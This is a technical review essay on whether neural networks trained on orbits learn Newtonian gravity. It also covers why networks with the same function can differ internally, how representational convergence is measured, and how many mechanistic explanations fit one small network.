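A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit because it cancels out of the equation for the planet's acceleration. A planet as heavy as Jupiter on the Earth's orbit would move almost exactly as the Earth does, although the Sun's pull on it would be 318 times stronger. In the main simulations, planetary masses ranged from a ten-millionth to a thousandth of the Sun's, so the force on planets following the same path could differ by a factor of 10,000. A planet's mass could also be inferred from its pull on other planets, which the simulation omitted, or from the star's small movement in response to the planet. Jupiter moves the Sun by about 0.005 AU, less than the width of one bin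 (0.014 AU).

The orbits do reflect the star's mass, because it affects how fast planets move at a given distance. So how much the objection matters depends on the test.

| Test | What determines the force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Force vectors in our solar system, scaled so that the largest on each orbit has length 1 | Positions alone | Poor predictions |
| Force strength in 10,000 systems, unscaled | Positions plus two labelled points on each test orbit | Five wrong formulas |
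| Two bodies of similar mass | Positions of both bodies over time | F proportional to m₁/eʳ |

The objection does not apply to the solar-system test because the scaling removes both masses, so only the direction to the Sun and the ratio of distances matter.

It does apply to the unscaled test, although the researchers added two labelled points from each test orbit to the training data to help the network. Since Fr² is constant along an orbit, a force of 4 at distance 2 implies a force of 1 at distance 4. But the planet's mass was not in the input, so the network had to store this constant in its weights for each of 1,000 orbits. The oracle received the masses directly. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence about whether the network had learned how gravity depends on distance.

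The objection does not apply to the third test, in which Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with masses between 0.0001 and 0.01 of the Sun's and positions measured from their common centre of mass. Suppose two bodies stay 4 AU apart, one 3 AU from the centre and the other 1 AU. Their masses must then be in the ratio 1 to 3. If they orbit every 89 years, Kepler's third law gives a total mass of 0.008 of the Sun's, so the masses are 0.002 and 0.006. The trajectories determine the masses and therefore the force. The formula recovered from the network's predictions was still wrong, which makes this test better evidence than the more striking list of five laws.

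However, these networks may be failing at something simpler than the law of gravity. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a similar transformer on two-body orbits and fine-tuned it with 25 force labels per orbit. The cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces averaged 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The force always points from the planet to the star, and the input includes both positions, so subtracting one from the other gives the direction without any law of gravity. The fine-tuned network still could not do this reliably. The average rose to 0.54 when the researchers measured coordinates relative to the star and used a training objective that linked the same planet's representations over time. These figures come from a single pretraining run, and the researchers left for later work the question of whether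 the strength of the predicted force scales correctly with mass.

Fine-tuning may also damage the representations it is meant to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that invasive adaptation, such as fine-tuning, corrupts the physics a network represents internally, and recommends linear probes instead. It acknowledges that linear probes do worse when the dynamics are strongly curved, as they are for a force whose direction changes as the planet moves.

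Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general-purpose language models from 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining forces were poor. In this test the ten given forces were enough to determine the rest, but the test covered only five solar systems, and the models have since been superseded.

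### Two past positions or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to the coordinate bins. Each bin's token starts with a random vector, so the network must learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe recovered a bin's coordinate from its vector with an R² of about 0.86. The coordinates it recovered for a circular orbit formed four blurred clumps.

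A network without a good map of space could still calculate distances, because each bin has its own vector, which later layers could convert into a coordinate. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that such a network cannot calculate distances, let alone forces. The accurate forecasts show that the network kept the positions. But a poor map could well make force hard to learn from a few labels. In smaller experiments on one-dimensional waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to maintain the quality of the map.

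Liu and colleagues then replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. At first, small errors accumulated as the network fed its own predictions back in, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the forecasts much more stable. With a well-chosen amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every dataset size the team tried.

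Next they varied how many past positions the network could use. They fixed the star at the origin and set GM to 1 for every orbit. They trained linear probes at many points inside each network and reported the best R². Some probes predicted the force's magnitude and its two components. Others predicted the ellipse's semi-major axis, its semi-minor axis and a vector along its major axis.

| Past positions | R² for force | R² for the ellipse | Long forecasts |
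|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 | More accurate |

At intermediate lengths, the scores changed steadily from one pattern to the other. Liu and colleagues call the two-position network Newtonian, because they think it calculates a force and uses it to compute the next position. They call the other Keplerian, because they think it fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues the curve.

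They chose two positions because Newton's law determines acceleration, and two nearby positions give a planet's location and approximate velocity. Two are enough only because GM never changes in their data. If the star's mass varied, as it did in the original experiment, measuring the acceleration would require a third position. The two-position result therefore does not show that a short context would have fixed the original network.

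### One orbit described in two ways

When GM is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and vice versa. The two descriptions therefore contain the same information.

The vector along the long axis, called the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, is a good example. Let the planet be at (x, y) with velocity (v_x, v_y), at distance r from the star, and let h = xv_y − yv_x, which is its angular momentum per unit mass. With GM = 1, the vector is

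A = (v_y h − x/r, −v_x h − y/r).

The vector A points towards the planet's closest approach to the star, and its length is the eccentricity of the ellipse. Suppose the planet is at (1, 0) with velocity (0, 1.2). Then h = 1.2 and A = (0.44, 0), so the eccentricity is 0.44. Half the long axis, a, satisfies 1/a = 2/r − v² = 0.56, so a is about 1.79. Half an orbit later, the planet is 2.57 from the star and moving at 0.47 in the opposite direction. The force has fallen from 1 to about 0.15, but A is still (0.44, 0).

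This quantity, which counts as Keplerian in the probe results, is constant only because of Newton's force law. Suppose the star pulled the planet inwards with some other acceleration f(r). Differentiating A gives a vector at right angles to the planet's direction, with size

h × (f(r) − 1/r²).

Unless the planet is moving straight towards or away from the star, A stays constant along its orbit only if f(r) = 1/r² everywhere on that orbit. A network that relied on A staying constant would therefore be relying on the inverse-square law, even if no linear probe could recover the force from any of its layers.

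The network given a hundred past positions also has the information needed to calculate the force, because with GM fixed at 1, the force depends only on the planet's current position, which is in the input. The difference in R² shows which quantities a linear formula can read out of each network, though both networks have enough information to calculate all of them.

### How much do the labels "Keplerian" and "Newtonian" explain?

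A high R² for force may follow almost automatically from accurate predictions in the two-position network. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration.

With Liu and colleagues' time step of 0.2, this gives the acceleration on a circular orbit of radius 1 to within about 0.3 per cent, though it is much less accurate for close passes by the star. If a layer contains the predicted next position and also keeps the two inputs in linear form, a probe can get the acceleration by adding and subtracting them, even if the network has no separate step that calculates force. Any accurate method of predicting from two positions could give the same result, including a large table of memorised examples.

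It is also hard to conclude from an R² of 0.9 that a network doesn't represent a quantity. Distances from the star range from 0.1 to 3.6 in these data, so the force varies by a factor of about 1,300, and a few close passes can account for most of its variance. A probe that is excellent except near the star could therefore get a much lower R² than one that is good everywhere.

Noise may explain why the longer context favours the ellipse. With noise of 0.1 in each coordinate, the amount that worked best, two positions 0.2 time units apart give a velocity with an error of about 0.7, while the speed on a circular orbit of radius 1 is only 1. The parameters of the ellipse are the same at all hundred points, so a network can estimate them more accurately by combining the points. Liu and colleagues also attribute the better forecasts to the ellipse's robustness to noise. The network they call Newtonian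 makes worse predictions than the other, so the two are not observationally equivalent.

The labels reasonably describe what is easiest to read from each network. It is less certain that they describe how the networks make predictions, because Liu and colleagues based the labels on probes and did not change the encoded quantities to see whether the predictions changed. If the long-context network uses an ellipse, overwriting its value of A should turn or stretch the predicted orbit accordingly. Another test would be to give the planet a sudden push after fifty positions. A network that fits one ellipse to its whole history should then make poor predictions, while one that relies on the last two positions should recover almost at once.

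Liu and colleagues speculate that networks which have learned the mechanism will generalise better to situations unlike their training data, but their experiments don't test this. The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* says that without the right inductive biases the law is "impossible to learn". The experiments support only the narrower claim that force was not linearly readable from particular networks until the researchers changed the inputs and shortened the context.

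### Networks with more physics built in

The name "Keplerian" would be easier to justify for a network whose predictions depended on orbital parameters. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical inventor who presents Emperor Rudolf II with a mechanical neural network for predicting the planets, and discusses whether it could understand the orbits as Kepler did. The network has parameters for the period, eccentricity and orientation of each orbit, and fixed rules turn these into positions around the Sun and then into angles in the sky. It would learn the geometric quantities only approximately.

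In *Discovering Physical Concepts with Neural Networks*, Iten and colleagues (2020) gave a network called SciNet the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth and trained it to predict later directions. They limited it to two latent variables and required each to change by a constant amount at every time step. The variables came to encode the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. These angles meet the requirement if the orbits are circular and the speeds constant, but the angle of Mars as seen from the Earth does not, because Mars sometimes appears to reverse direction.

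Requiring a constant change at each step greatly narrows the choice of representation, but any invertible linear mixture of the two angles also meets this requirement. The requirement alone therefore can't separate the Earth's angle from Mars's. Finding these angles also doesn't show that the Earth moves, because Tycho's system contains the same two angles.

Lemos and colleagues (2023), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered Newton's law of gravitation from about thirty years of real trajectories of the Sun, the planets and the major moons. Their graph network treats each body as a node and each pair of bodies as a connection, and one shared function calculates the force along every connection. After training, symbolic regression on the predicted forces gave an inverse-square law in which the force is proportional to the product of the masses. The network also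 learned the masses, which the researchers had not provided.

The researchers had built in two of Newton's laws of motion: acceleration is force divided by mass, and two bodies pull on each other with equal and opposite forces. They had also required the force law to be the same in every place and direction. The rule of equal and opposite forces helps with the problem of the cancelled mass, because when a planet noticeably moves its moons or neighbours, that motion determines its mass relative to theirs. But trajectories determine masses only up to a common scale. If every mass and force is doubled and G is halved, the accelerations stay the same and the formula for gravity still holds.

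With these assumptions built in, Lemos and colleagues' network only had to find how force depends on distance and mass. Vafa and colleagues' transformer had to find a useful representation of space, the idea of force and the law of gravitation, with only the next position as a training signal. The transformer's failure is therefore compatible with the other network's success, and comparing them does not show which of the built-in assumptions was necessary.

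Christou and colleagues tried adding smaller pieces of physics to a transformer that still predicts tokens. In one version, they trained it to predict each planet's angular momentum as well as its next position. The model's squared position error over 128 steps, averaged over three runs, fell from 1.08 to 0.14 AU². Some of this improvement may have come from the velocities and masses used to calculate the angular-momentum labels. When the researchers gave both versions velocities and masses as inputs, the error was 0.23 AU² without angular-momentum training and 0.14 AU² with it, and the version with this training did better in only three of five runs.

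More accurate models did not always follow physical laws more closely. The most accurate transformer used the distances and relative motions of pairs of bodies, and its squared error was 0.06 AU². A version without this feature had an error of 0.20 AU², but its predicted orbits conserved angular momentum better.

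## How far networks trained on the same task differ inside

The transformers trained on orbits had different inputs, context lengths and training objectives, so their internal differences aren't surprising. But two networks can have different hidden layers even when they compute the same function. The simplest case is a two-layer linear network.

### One function, many hidden layers

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden layer h, then multiplies h by a second matrix W₂ to get the output. As with the last layer of a label predictor, any invertible matrix G can change the hidden layer to Gh without changing the output, because

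W₂W₁ = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁).

Suppose W₁ and W₂ are both the 2 by 2 identity matrix, so the network copies its input. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles in the hidden layer, with a cosine of 0. Multiplying the hidden values by a matrix G with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.1) changes them to (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which have a cosine of 0.995. The new output matrix, G⁻¹, has rows (1, −10) and (0, 10) and turns (1, 0.1) back into (0, 1). Someone comparing the hidden layers would conclude that the two inputs are unrelated in one network and almost identical in the other, even though both networks give the same output for every input.

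Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, found all the weights that give a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training error. They summarised each hidden layer by its similarity matrix, which lists the dot product of the hidden values for every pair of inputs. The optimal weights allow almost any similarity matrix, partly because the hidden layer can carry information irrelevant to the task as long as the second layer's weights cancel it. For a task that involved assigning items to places in a hierarchy, they found optimal weights for which the items' hidden values, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant.

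The similarity matrix becomes unique if the solution must also minimise either the sum of squared weights or the sum of the squared hidden values and squared output weights. In both cases, the hidden layer can still be rotated or reflected. The two requirements generally give different similarity matrices, so two networks with the same function can differ if each minimises a different quantity.

Noise in the weights gives a reason to prefer small norms. In the 2 by 2 example, adding independent noise of variance σ² to every weight raises the expected squared error, summed over the two inputs, by

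2σ²(‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²),

plus a much smaller term that is the same for both networks. Here H contains the hidden values and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The bracket is 2 + 2 = 4 for the original network and 2.01 + 201 = 203 for the altered one, so the same noise does about fifty times as much damage. Noise in the inputs does equal damage to both, because its effect depends only on the product W₂W₁. Braun and colleagues prove that this holds generally in two-layer linear networks: robustness to weight noise determines the similarity matrix, but robustness to input noise and good performance on new data do not.

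They also tested a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. They reshaped its hidden values for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. Alterations that preserve the output exactly, such as copying a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, also changed the similarity matrix. As in the linear case, weight noise harmed networks with rescaled, copied or useless extra units more than it harmed the originals.

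### What training leaves to chance

Constructions like the elephant wouldn't arise by accident, so they don't show how much ordinary training runs differ. A network with one hidden unit shows how the starting weights can affect the result. The unit multiplies its input by e, and the output layer multiplies the result by w. The network is trained to copy its input, which it does perfectly when ew = 1. If gradient descent takes very small steps, e² and w² change at the same rate, so e² − w² keeps its starting value. A run that starts with e = 2 and w = 0 ends with e² = 4.24, while one that starts with e = 0.1 and w = 0 ends with e² = 1.005.

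In a network with these two units side by side, each unit copies one of two uncorrelated inputs. The input pairs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but their hidden values have a cosine of 0.62. If both units had started with weights near zero, the cosine would have stayed near 0. The difference comes from the starting weights, so more training data wouldn't remove it.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove a general version for linear autoencoders and show that weight decay, a training penalty on squared weights, removes this dependence on the starting point. In the one-unit network, e² + w² is smallest for a given product ew when e and w are equal. But several of the theory's predictions failed on trained networks that did not meet its assumptions. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) describes another solvable linear model, in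 which representations can align perfectly even though most of the weights that minimise the loss do not align them.

### Measurements on 3,400 recurrent networks

A recurrent network updates its hidden values at each time step, using their previous values and a new input. Neuroscientists train such networks as models of brain circuits and often study a single trained network in detail. This is risky because networks with identical training settings can reach qualitatively different solutions, as *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) showed.

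Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured the spread in 3,400 networks. The four tasks were to remember the last signal on each of several channels, to compare two pulses separated by a delay, to generate sine waves, and to track a position from speed and direction. For each version of a task they trained 50 networks from different random weights and stopped them at a similar training error. They compared the networks at three levels:

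- **Behaviour:** how much the networks' errors varied when the trial or the delay was twice as long as in training.
- **Dynamics:** how differently the hidden values changed over time. For each network, the researchers fitted a linear rule that predicts the next state from recent ones, and compared the rules after the best rotation or reflection.
- **Weights:** how far apart the recurrent weight matrices were after the best reordering of units.

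| What increased | Spread in dynamics | Spread in weights | Spread in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| Strength of feature learning | Fell | Rose | Rose |
| Network width | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | Fell | Fell | Fell |

The researchers made tasks more complex by adding channels (from 3 to 32 in the memory task), lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output. Harder tasks seem to leave fewer dynamics that can solve them. They also move the weights further from their random starting points, which may be why the final weights differ more between networks.

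Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal features instead of relying on its random initial ones. Widening a network normally weakens feature learning, which can increase how much dynamics differ between networks. Huang and colleagues therefore held feature learning constant when they varied width, so their result does not mean that widening a network alone makes its solutions more consistent.

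The three measures describe the networks much more fully than training error alone, but similar dynamics, as measured here, do not imply similar representations. When Huang and colleagues compared the hidden values directly, the four factors did not constrain them in the same way as the dynamics. Networks that performed equally well in training also behaved differently on longer trials, so they were not computing the same function.

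Ordinary training may also miss many solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised each new network if a linear formula could predict its activity from that of earlier networks. These networks held information in constantly changing patterns of activity instead of the usual stable ones, and sometimes did better in difficult conditions outside the training data. So if fifty training runs produce similar networks, that is evidence of what the training method tends to find, but much weaker evidence that the task has only one solution.

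### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition, in which 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock, became a standard example because researchers could work out the algorithms in detail. Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer placed each number on a circle and added the angles. For a number a, the network represents the angle ka by its cosine and sine, where k is 30 degrees per hour for a twelve-hour clock. Multiplying these values gives the angle of the sum:

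cos k(a + b) = cos ka cos kb − sin ka sin kb,

with a similar formula for the sine. The network then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos k(a + b − c), which is greatest when c is correct. This is the "clock" algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks and found that many used another method. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. For 8 and 6, at 240 and 180 degrees, the average lies at 210 degrees and 0.87 of the way out from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out, the score for an answer c is

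|cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos k(a + b − c).

The first factor is the distance of the average from the centre. This distance is zero for 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, so every answer gets the same score. The networks compensate for this weakness by combining several values of k, and with an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite. Whether a network used the clock or the pizza method changed sharply with its width and the strength of its attention (the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions). Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel.

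The two algorithms can give the same answers, but their scores differ because only the pizza algorithm's depend on a − b. The algorithms therefore compute different functions, and someone could tell them apart by their scores without looking inside the networks.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, for example, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 together determine a whole number below 15. In a pizza network with modulus 59, some units repeat their response 15 times around the circle, or about every 3.93 numbers. A unit of this kind that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, so it roughly detects a remainder after dividing by 4. Other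 groups of units have different spacings, and together the groups identify the answer. The same pattern appears in a clock network.

This is a good description of what the networks share, but the earlier distinction still holds because averaging two points and multiplying their coordinates are different operations. Researchers who want to predict which pairs of numbers give weak scores need to know which operation a network uses, though the shared description may be enough to explain why several frequencies are useful.

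### The case for convergence

Some researchers think these differences become less important as networks grow. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Huh and colleagues mainly measured similarity by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, they found the k other inputs with the most similar representations in each network and calculated the fraction that the two lists shared. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave the vision model a picture from Wikipedia and the language model its caption. Better language models had more overlap with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a range of tasks resembled each other more than weak ones did.

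The highest overlap between language and vision models was about 0.16 out of 1, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Random lists of ten drawn from 1,024 inputs would share about 0.1, so the agreement is far above chance but still small. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

There are three proposed explanations for convergence. The first is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. The second is that larger networks are better able to reach an optimal representation, if one exists, and the third is that deep networks tend to find simple solutions. The results on recurrent dynamics support the first, at least in small networks. The second is not enough without the third, because a larger hidden layer also allows more ways to compute the same function. The linear examples show how a preference for small weights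 could narrow the choice among them.

Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world of discrete events. A contrastive learner, which learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred together from random pairs, does best when the dot product of two representations equals

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

apart from a constant. P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If two events occur together three times as often as chance predicts, the value is log 3, or about 1.10. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, the value is the same for pictures and captions. Both learners then have the same distances between all events, and their representations differ only by a rigid map.

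Real pictures and captions don't match one to one. A sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to photograph, and a short caption leaves out most of a picture. Huh and colleagues found that longer, more detailed captions increased the agreement between models, which fits their argument. They also built a map of colours from how often colours occurred together in images, and it resembled the maps from language models and from human perception. The mathematics and the colour experiment make a good case that shared statistics can produce similar representations, but they do not show that large models have nearly reached a common endpoint.

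### Neighbours, distances and chance

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), depends more on the overall layout of the representations. To calculate it, one subtracts the average representation from each network's representations, lists the dot products between all pairs, and takes the cosine between the two networks' lists. Rotating a network's representations or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change CKA. If each layer contains just one number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two networks' values.

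Two networks can score high on CKA and low on neighbour overlap, or the reverse. Suppose one network places six inputs at 0, 1, 3, 100, 101 and 103, and another places the same inputs at 0, 3, 1, 100, 103 and 101. CKA is 0.999, but no input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. Now suppose one network places eight inputs in four pairs, each 1 apart, starting at 0, 10, 20 and 30, and another places the same pairs starting at 10, 30, 0 and 20. Every input keeps its nearest neighbour, but CKA is almost zero.

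CKA also has a higher baseline than neighbour overlap, whose baseline is about 0.01 for ten neighbours, whatever the models' width. If a researcher randomly mismatches pictures and captions, the expected CKA for 1,024 inputs is about 0.1 when both layers have an effective dimension of 100, and about 0.5 when it is 500. Wider models can therefore score as more alike even when they aren't. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers raises the score further, especially in deep models, which have more layers to try.

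*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing of inputs many times, repeating the search over layers each time, and measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and language-model performance from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the global layout, and calls this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

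*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that comparing CKA with neighbour overlap changes two things at once. CKA is more global, but it also uses distances, while neighbour overlap uses only the identities of the neighbours. The paper therefore adds a measure based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the inputs with the smallest total length. The fraction of links shared by two networks' trees rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did. The paper then gives less credit for shared links whose lengths differ. As this requirement became stricter, the trend with size weakened for both neighbours and trees.

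Stricter requirements were bound to lower the scores, so the weaker trend is the informative result. It is good evidence that agreement about which inputs are related is more robust than agreement about distances. The evidence for global agreement is less convincing. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88 per cent of those the trees shared, so the tree measure mostly captured local agreement.

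Shi and colleagues also question the correction for CKA. Suppose the best-matching layers score 0.40 and would score 0.10 by chance, while another pair of layers would score 0.35 by chance. Calibrating the maximum over layers compares 0.40 with a threshold of at least about 0.35, even though the layers that scored 0.40 would score only 0.10 by chance. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this kind of calibration changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layers in advance, the calibrated trend kept its original sign. Searching through layers still requires a correction, but this one can remove a real trend, so global convergence remains an open question.

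| Measure | What two networks must share for a perfect score | Reported trend with model size or performance |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | The nearest neighbours of each input | Remains after calibration |
| Spanning-tree overlap | The links in the shortest tree | Remains, but mostly reflects nearest neighbours |
| CKA | All distances, up to a common scale | Depends on how researchers choose layers and calibrate |
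| Overlap weighted by distance | The links and their normalised lengths | Weakens as the requirement gets stricter |

Measured similarity also depends on the number of inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that neighbour overlap between vision and language models collapsed on larger test sets unless the number of neighbours grew in proportion. Ten neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of about a thousand inputs but the closest 0.001 per cent of a million, so the larger test requires agreement about much finer distinctions. The results from small and large tests can both be right, because the models may agree on broad groups of pictures but not on the ten pictures most like a given one.

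Different training objectives could also preserve neighbours while changing distances. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, two kinds of contrastive learner arrive at squared distances related by

D′ = 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)),

where t is a fixed parameter of the model. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. Their order is the same, so every neighbour list and spanning tree is the same, but CKA stays below 1 however much data the learners receive. This may explain part of the pattern in large models, though their objectives and data are much less tidy than the theorem requires.

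### Shared inputs and shared architecture

Even a high, well-calibrated score does not show that training made two networks similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which studies language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports an average CKA of 0.864 for randomly initialised models and 0.612 for trained ones. It attributes much of the similarity to the transformer architecture, and the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data statistics. Because the study concerns language models with similar designs, it doesn't explain why better language models agree more closely with vision models.

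Untrained networks can look similar because they receive related inputs. Shuffling the inputs does not correct for this, because it estimates how similar two networks would look if their inputs were unrelated. Untrained networks tested on the same inputs would be a better baseline for deciding how much similarity comes from learning. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the broader point that a representation depends on both the model and the data fed to it.

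Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument relies on shared data statistics, so those statistics are not a rival to their explanation. The disagreement is about whether such statistics amount to a model of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlation-based measures cannot determine what a representation is about, and suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever structure produces their observations. For example, if wolves almost always appear in snow in both photographs and captions, two models could have closely matching internal values for wolves that also respond to snow.

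## Several explanations of one trained network

Researchers who can inspect every weight of a trained network may still disagree about how to explain what it computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check a large share of the possible explanations, and they usually found many that passed the standard tests.

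### Starting from a circuit or from an algorithm

An explanation of this kind consists of an algorithm and a mapping that specifies which parts of the network carry out each step. Researchers can look for either one first.

In a circuit-first search, researchers look for a subset of neurons and connections that reproduces the network's outputs, then work out what each neuron in it does. They judge the subset by its circuit error, the fraction of inputs on which it disagrees with the full network. A perfect circuit has an error of zero.

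In an algorithm-first search, researchers propose an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its variables under intervention. To test a set of neurons, they run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and copy those neurons' values from the source run into the base run. They make the matching change in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of base–source pairs for which the outputs agree.

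The XOR function is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for it computes OR (at least one input is 1) and NAND (the inputs are not both 1), and answers 1 if both hold. On the base input (0, 0), OR is 0 and NAND is 1, and on the source input (1, 1), OR is 1. Copying the source's OR value into the base run makes both conditions hold, so the algorithm answers 1, even though XOR is 0 for both inputs. If copying the values of certain neurons from the source run into the base run also makes the network answer 1, that is better evidence that the network uses this algorithm than correct answers on ordinary inputs.

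### The explanations of one XOR network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and ran each remaining circuit as a separate network. For each circuit that computed XOR perfectly, they went through the layers in order and listed the logic gates that matched each neuron's values. They also tested two algorithms against every subset of neurons.

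They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 1, and there were 159 perfect minimal mappings between them and the network. ("Minimal" means that the count leaves out mappings that are only narrower versions of others.)

There are more explanations than there are different ideas in them. Méloux and colleagues studied another network of the same design, which had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations, and listed all 24 interpretations of one circuit. A neuron in the first hidden layer is a NAND gate in half of them and a NOR gate (1 only when both inputs are 0) in the other half. The neuron's value is high when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. A cut-off of −0.003 makes it a NAND gate, and one of 0.321 makes it a NOR gate. If the explanation could use a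 variable with three values, the neuron would count the inputs that are 1, and both readings would follow from that count. Part of the ambiguity therefore comes from the rule that every variable must be binary.

The competing algorithms were also similar. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect mappings in this network. One formula uses NAND and OR, while another uses AND and NOR on the same two neurons, so the two differ only in which value of each neuron counts as 1. The other two add a redundant step. All four compute XOR as "at least one input, but not both". The mappings differ in location, however, since either of two neurons could serve as the OR gate.

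### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many small networks while changing one condition at a time.

| Change | Interpretations of circuits | Mappings of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per hidden layer, from 2 to 5 | Median rose from 38 to 910,000 | Median rose from 8 to 3,700 |
| Logic gates learned at once, from 1 to 6 | Fell up to four gates, then no clear change | Fell up to four gates, then no clear change |
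| Noise added to the training inputs | Average rose from 107,000 to 285,000 | No clear change |
| Training continued to a lower loss | Little change below a loss of 0.1 | Slightly fewer algorithms at 10⁻⁵ or below |
| Less balanced mix of training inputs | Rose | No clear change |

In the experiment on network size, fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These figures leave out networks in which the search found no explanation. The search skipped circuits that kept more than 70 per cent of the network, because there were too many to list, so the true number of circuits is higher.

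Learning several gates probably reduced the number of explanations because it left the network with less spare capacity. Large language models learn far more tasks, but they also have far more neurons, and the experiments don't show which effect is stronger at that scale.

The researchers also ran a test on images, training a network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. They then searched its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit of this form or at least 3,209. But the part they searched was as small as the XOR networks, and they did not count how many different algorithms the circuits carried out.

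The results for small networks show that zero circuit error and perfect IIA do not guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues also found that choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so these results don't establish how many explanations a large model has. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why it would.

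### Maps that can fit any network to any algorithm

Training usually spreads a variable over many neurons, so a search through sets of individual neurons may miss it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network trained on the hierarchical equality task. The network receives two pairs of objects and outputs whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither, as opposed to just one. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. No set of neurons matched this algorithm, but a match appeared after a hidden layer was rotated.

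Distributed alignment search searches for such rotations. It applies an invertible map φ to the hidden values h, replaces some coordinates of φ(h) with those from the source input, and maps the result back to hidden values with φ⁻¹. Gradient descent adjusts φ until the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's as often as possible.

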